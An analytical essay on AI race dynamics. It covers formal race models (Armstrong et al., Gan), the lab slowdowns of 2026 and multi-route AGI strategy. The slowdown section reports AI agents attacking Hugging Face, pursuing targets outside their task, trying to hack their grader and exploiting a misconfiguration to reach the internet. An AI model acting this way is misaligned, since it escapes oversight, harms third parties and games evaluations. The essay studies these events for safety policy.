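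Serving customers also uses chips. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

Competition has probably sped up AI progress on balance, since a single lab would be unlikely to raise as much money as several rivals have. But no public measurement separates the effect of rivalry from those of better chips and coding agents.

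### Trading safety for speed

A lab can also go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

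A larger µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams' enmity, e, is 0 if they don't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success seems as bad to them as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε/n to the chance that it wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

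s = µ/(en).

If this value is greater than 1, the teams take every precaution. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for each case.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| only their own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Disaster is much more likely here when there are more teams, and when teams know more about their own strength and their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a close rival has a reason to neglect safety.

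Both results have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of skill set at µ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took safety risks.

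Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case with no information, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which routes led there. If that is right, strong evidence that one route works could make the race more dangerous, because each lab would know better how close it was to winning. Secrecy is a poor remedy because, as they point out, it can interfere with building trust, which labs would need to agree to slow down.

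The model is very simple. Each team chooses its safety level once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Limited evidence supports its basic mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent did and on fear of falling behind, as well as on their attitude to risk. But the risk in the experiment fell on the person who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm people who had been careful.

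### How much would a common rule slow the race?

Gan's model includes that shared risk. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates by moving faster, but gets all the benefit of being more likely to win the prize. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a rule set the same research share for every lab, chosen to suit their joint interests, this would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%.

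The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race that fast. The model therefore gives no independent evidence of how fast labs race or how dangerous racing is. It is more informative about how hard it would be to slow the labs down.

In the model, progress depends on the square root of research computing, and the amount of computing available doubles every six months. If x is the share of computing that goes to research on capabilities, the period lasts T months, where

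2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

Halving the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period by only about four months, to 22.1 months, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. Stretching the period to 69 months would require cutting the share to about 0.06%, so the common rule would amount to a near halt at first.

Giving safety work more computing helps less than giving it more time. If every lab raised safety's share of its computing from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. This result depends on Gan's assumption that half of the usual progress on safety needs no dedicated computing, so time alone helps a lot. If only one lab adopts the common rule, its rivals slow down, but less than they would if they adopted it too.

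### What happened when labs slowed down in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in the second half of 2026. Condon dates the first halt to July, after a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out the attack, going after targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack into the system grading them.

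On August 7, OpenAI was slowing work on its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. The company announced a broader slowdown on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as reasons. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources toward safety. According to Axios, this pause covered some reinforcement learning and lasted two weeks.

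OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, because a research model had exploited a faulty configuration to get some access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Condon reports that the company stopped hours after disclosing on September 25 that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's later account, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

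Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new model. The release dates don't show how much research OpenAI lost.

Rivals responded mostly with statements rather than actions. Siddiqui reports that Altman told staff in September about a possible pause coordinated with other labs. Amodei published his call to slow down on September 12, and Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, soon said they agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown*.

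Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each lab with employee-level access, labs in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. Amodei warned that some coordination among companies is legally difficult without government support. Later that month, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The White House accord that six companies signed on September 29 covers safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, doesn't limit speed.

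Public reports don't show that any rival stopped training because OpenAI had. METR's assessment found that Anthropic was still improving its models at about twice the old pace in October, although the assessment could not have detected a slowdown of a few weeks.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is substantial when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post noted that OpenAI had already had to slow down by about as much. This sequence fits Gan's prediction that a rival partly slows down, but Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own standards. Another commenter asked whether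 the delay was just a normal gap between training runs.

The delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates from the AI Futures Project's model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A waiting period, during which a lab can't use a new model for AI research, would have a larger effect. Anthropic is trying one of 14 days. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

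Whether delays of this size matter depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary.

Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that by staying at the front, Anthropic also pushes other labs to race toward superintelligence. A rival can respond in both ways, copying a safety practice while using its new models to go faster.

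### Is a broad portfolio a hedge against harm?

Pursuing several routes can protect against technical failure, but it doesn't necessarily make AGI safer. It could if some routes are easier to control than others, since society can choose a safer route only if someone has developed more than one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest favoring technical approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage, but they don't name any.

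The routes seem to need different safety methods. OpenAI watches for misbehavior partly by monitoring its models' written reasoning, which would not work on a JEPA that plans with unreadable lists of numbers. However, a planner with an explicit goal might be easier to constrain in other ways. A household robot needs safeguards against physical accidents that a coding agent can't cause.

The main argument against a broad portfolio is that extra routes leave less time for safety work. In the earlier illustration, self-improvement alone takes five years on average, and the first of three independent routes to succeed takes 2.7. Suppose safety research also needs five years on average, with the same kind of random wait. AGI then arrives before the safety work is finished 50% of the time with one route and 65% with three.

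The problem gets worse if each route needs its own safety methods. If safety researchers split equally among the three routes, and each third takes three times as long as the whole group would, the safety methods for the first route to succeed would be unfinished 85% of the time. Differences between routes therefore help only if researchers find out early which route is safer, or if enough of them work on each one.

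These figures are for the case where world models and robotics get additional money. If the money came from coding agents' funding instead, AGI might arrive later. Suppose self-improving coding agents would have a 0.2 chance per year of reaching AGI if they got all the effort, world models would have a 0.1 chance if they got it all, and each chance is proportional to effort. Dividing the effort equally gives a combined chance of 0.15 per year, so the mean wait rises from five years to 6.7. If returns to effort diminish strongly, the same division could make AGI arrive sooner.

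A second route also makes progress toward AGI harder to pause. If labs stopped work on self-improvement for two years but continued on the other two routes, the chance of AGI in that time would fall from 52% to 28%. In practice, the pause would also slow the other routes, which use coding agents to write software, but it might free up chips and researchers for them. But if AGI needs all three routes, stopping any one of them is enough to hold it back.

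Lifland favors limiting the computing power that labs use for AI research. Such a limit would cover every route that needs many chips, while a waiting period on new coding agents would mainly slow self-improvement. Neither rule would help much if it left out many developers, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI programs in 37 countries.

A second route to AGI is most valuable for safety if the first proves too dangerous to continue and labs or governments would otherwise press on with it for lack of an alternative. If they would abandon the first route anyway, they would avoid the harm without a second one, which would only preserve AGI's benefits. Labs are reluctant to fall behind, so they might plausibly press on. But the second route has to be far enough along for them to switch to it, and that progress also makes it more likely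 to reach AGI first.

Nelson's advice to run projects in parallel while they are cheap is a partial solution. A government could pay for small prototypes on several routes, together with research on how to control each one, without paying to scale them all up. This would keep an alternative available and probably bring AGI forward much less than three full-scale races would. But a successful prototype would attract private money, and the government might not be able to stop a company from scaling it up.
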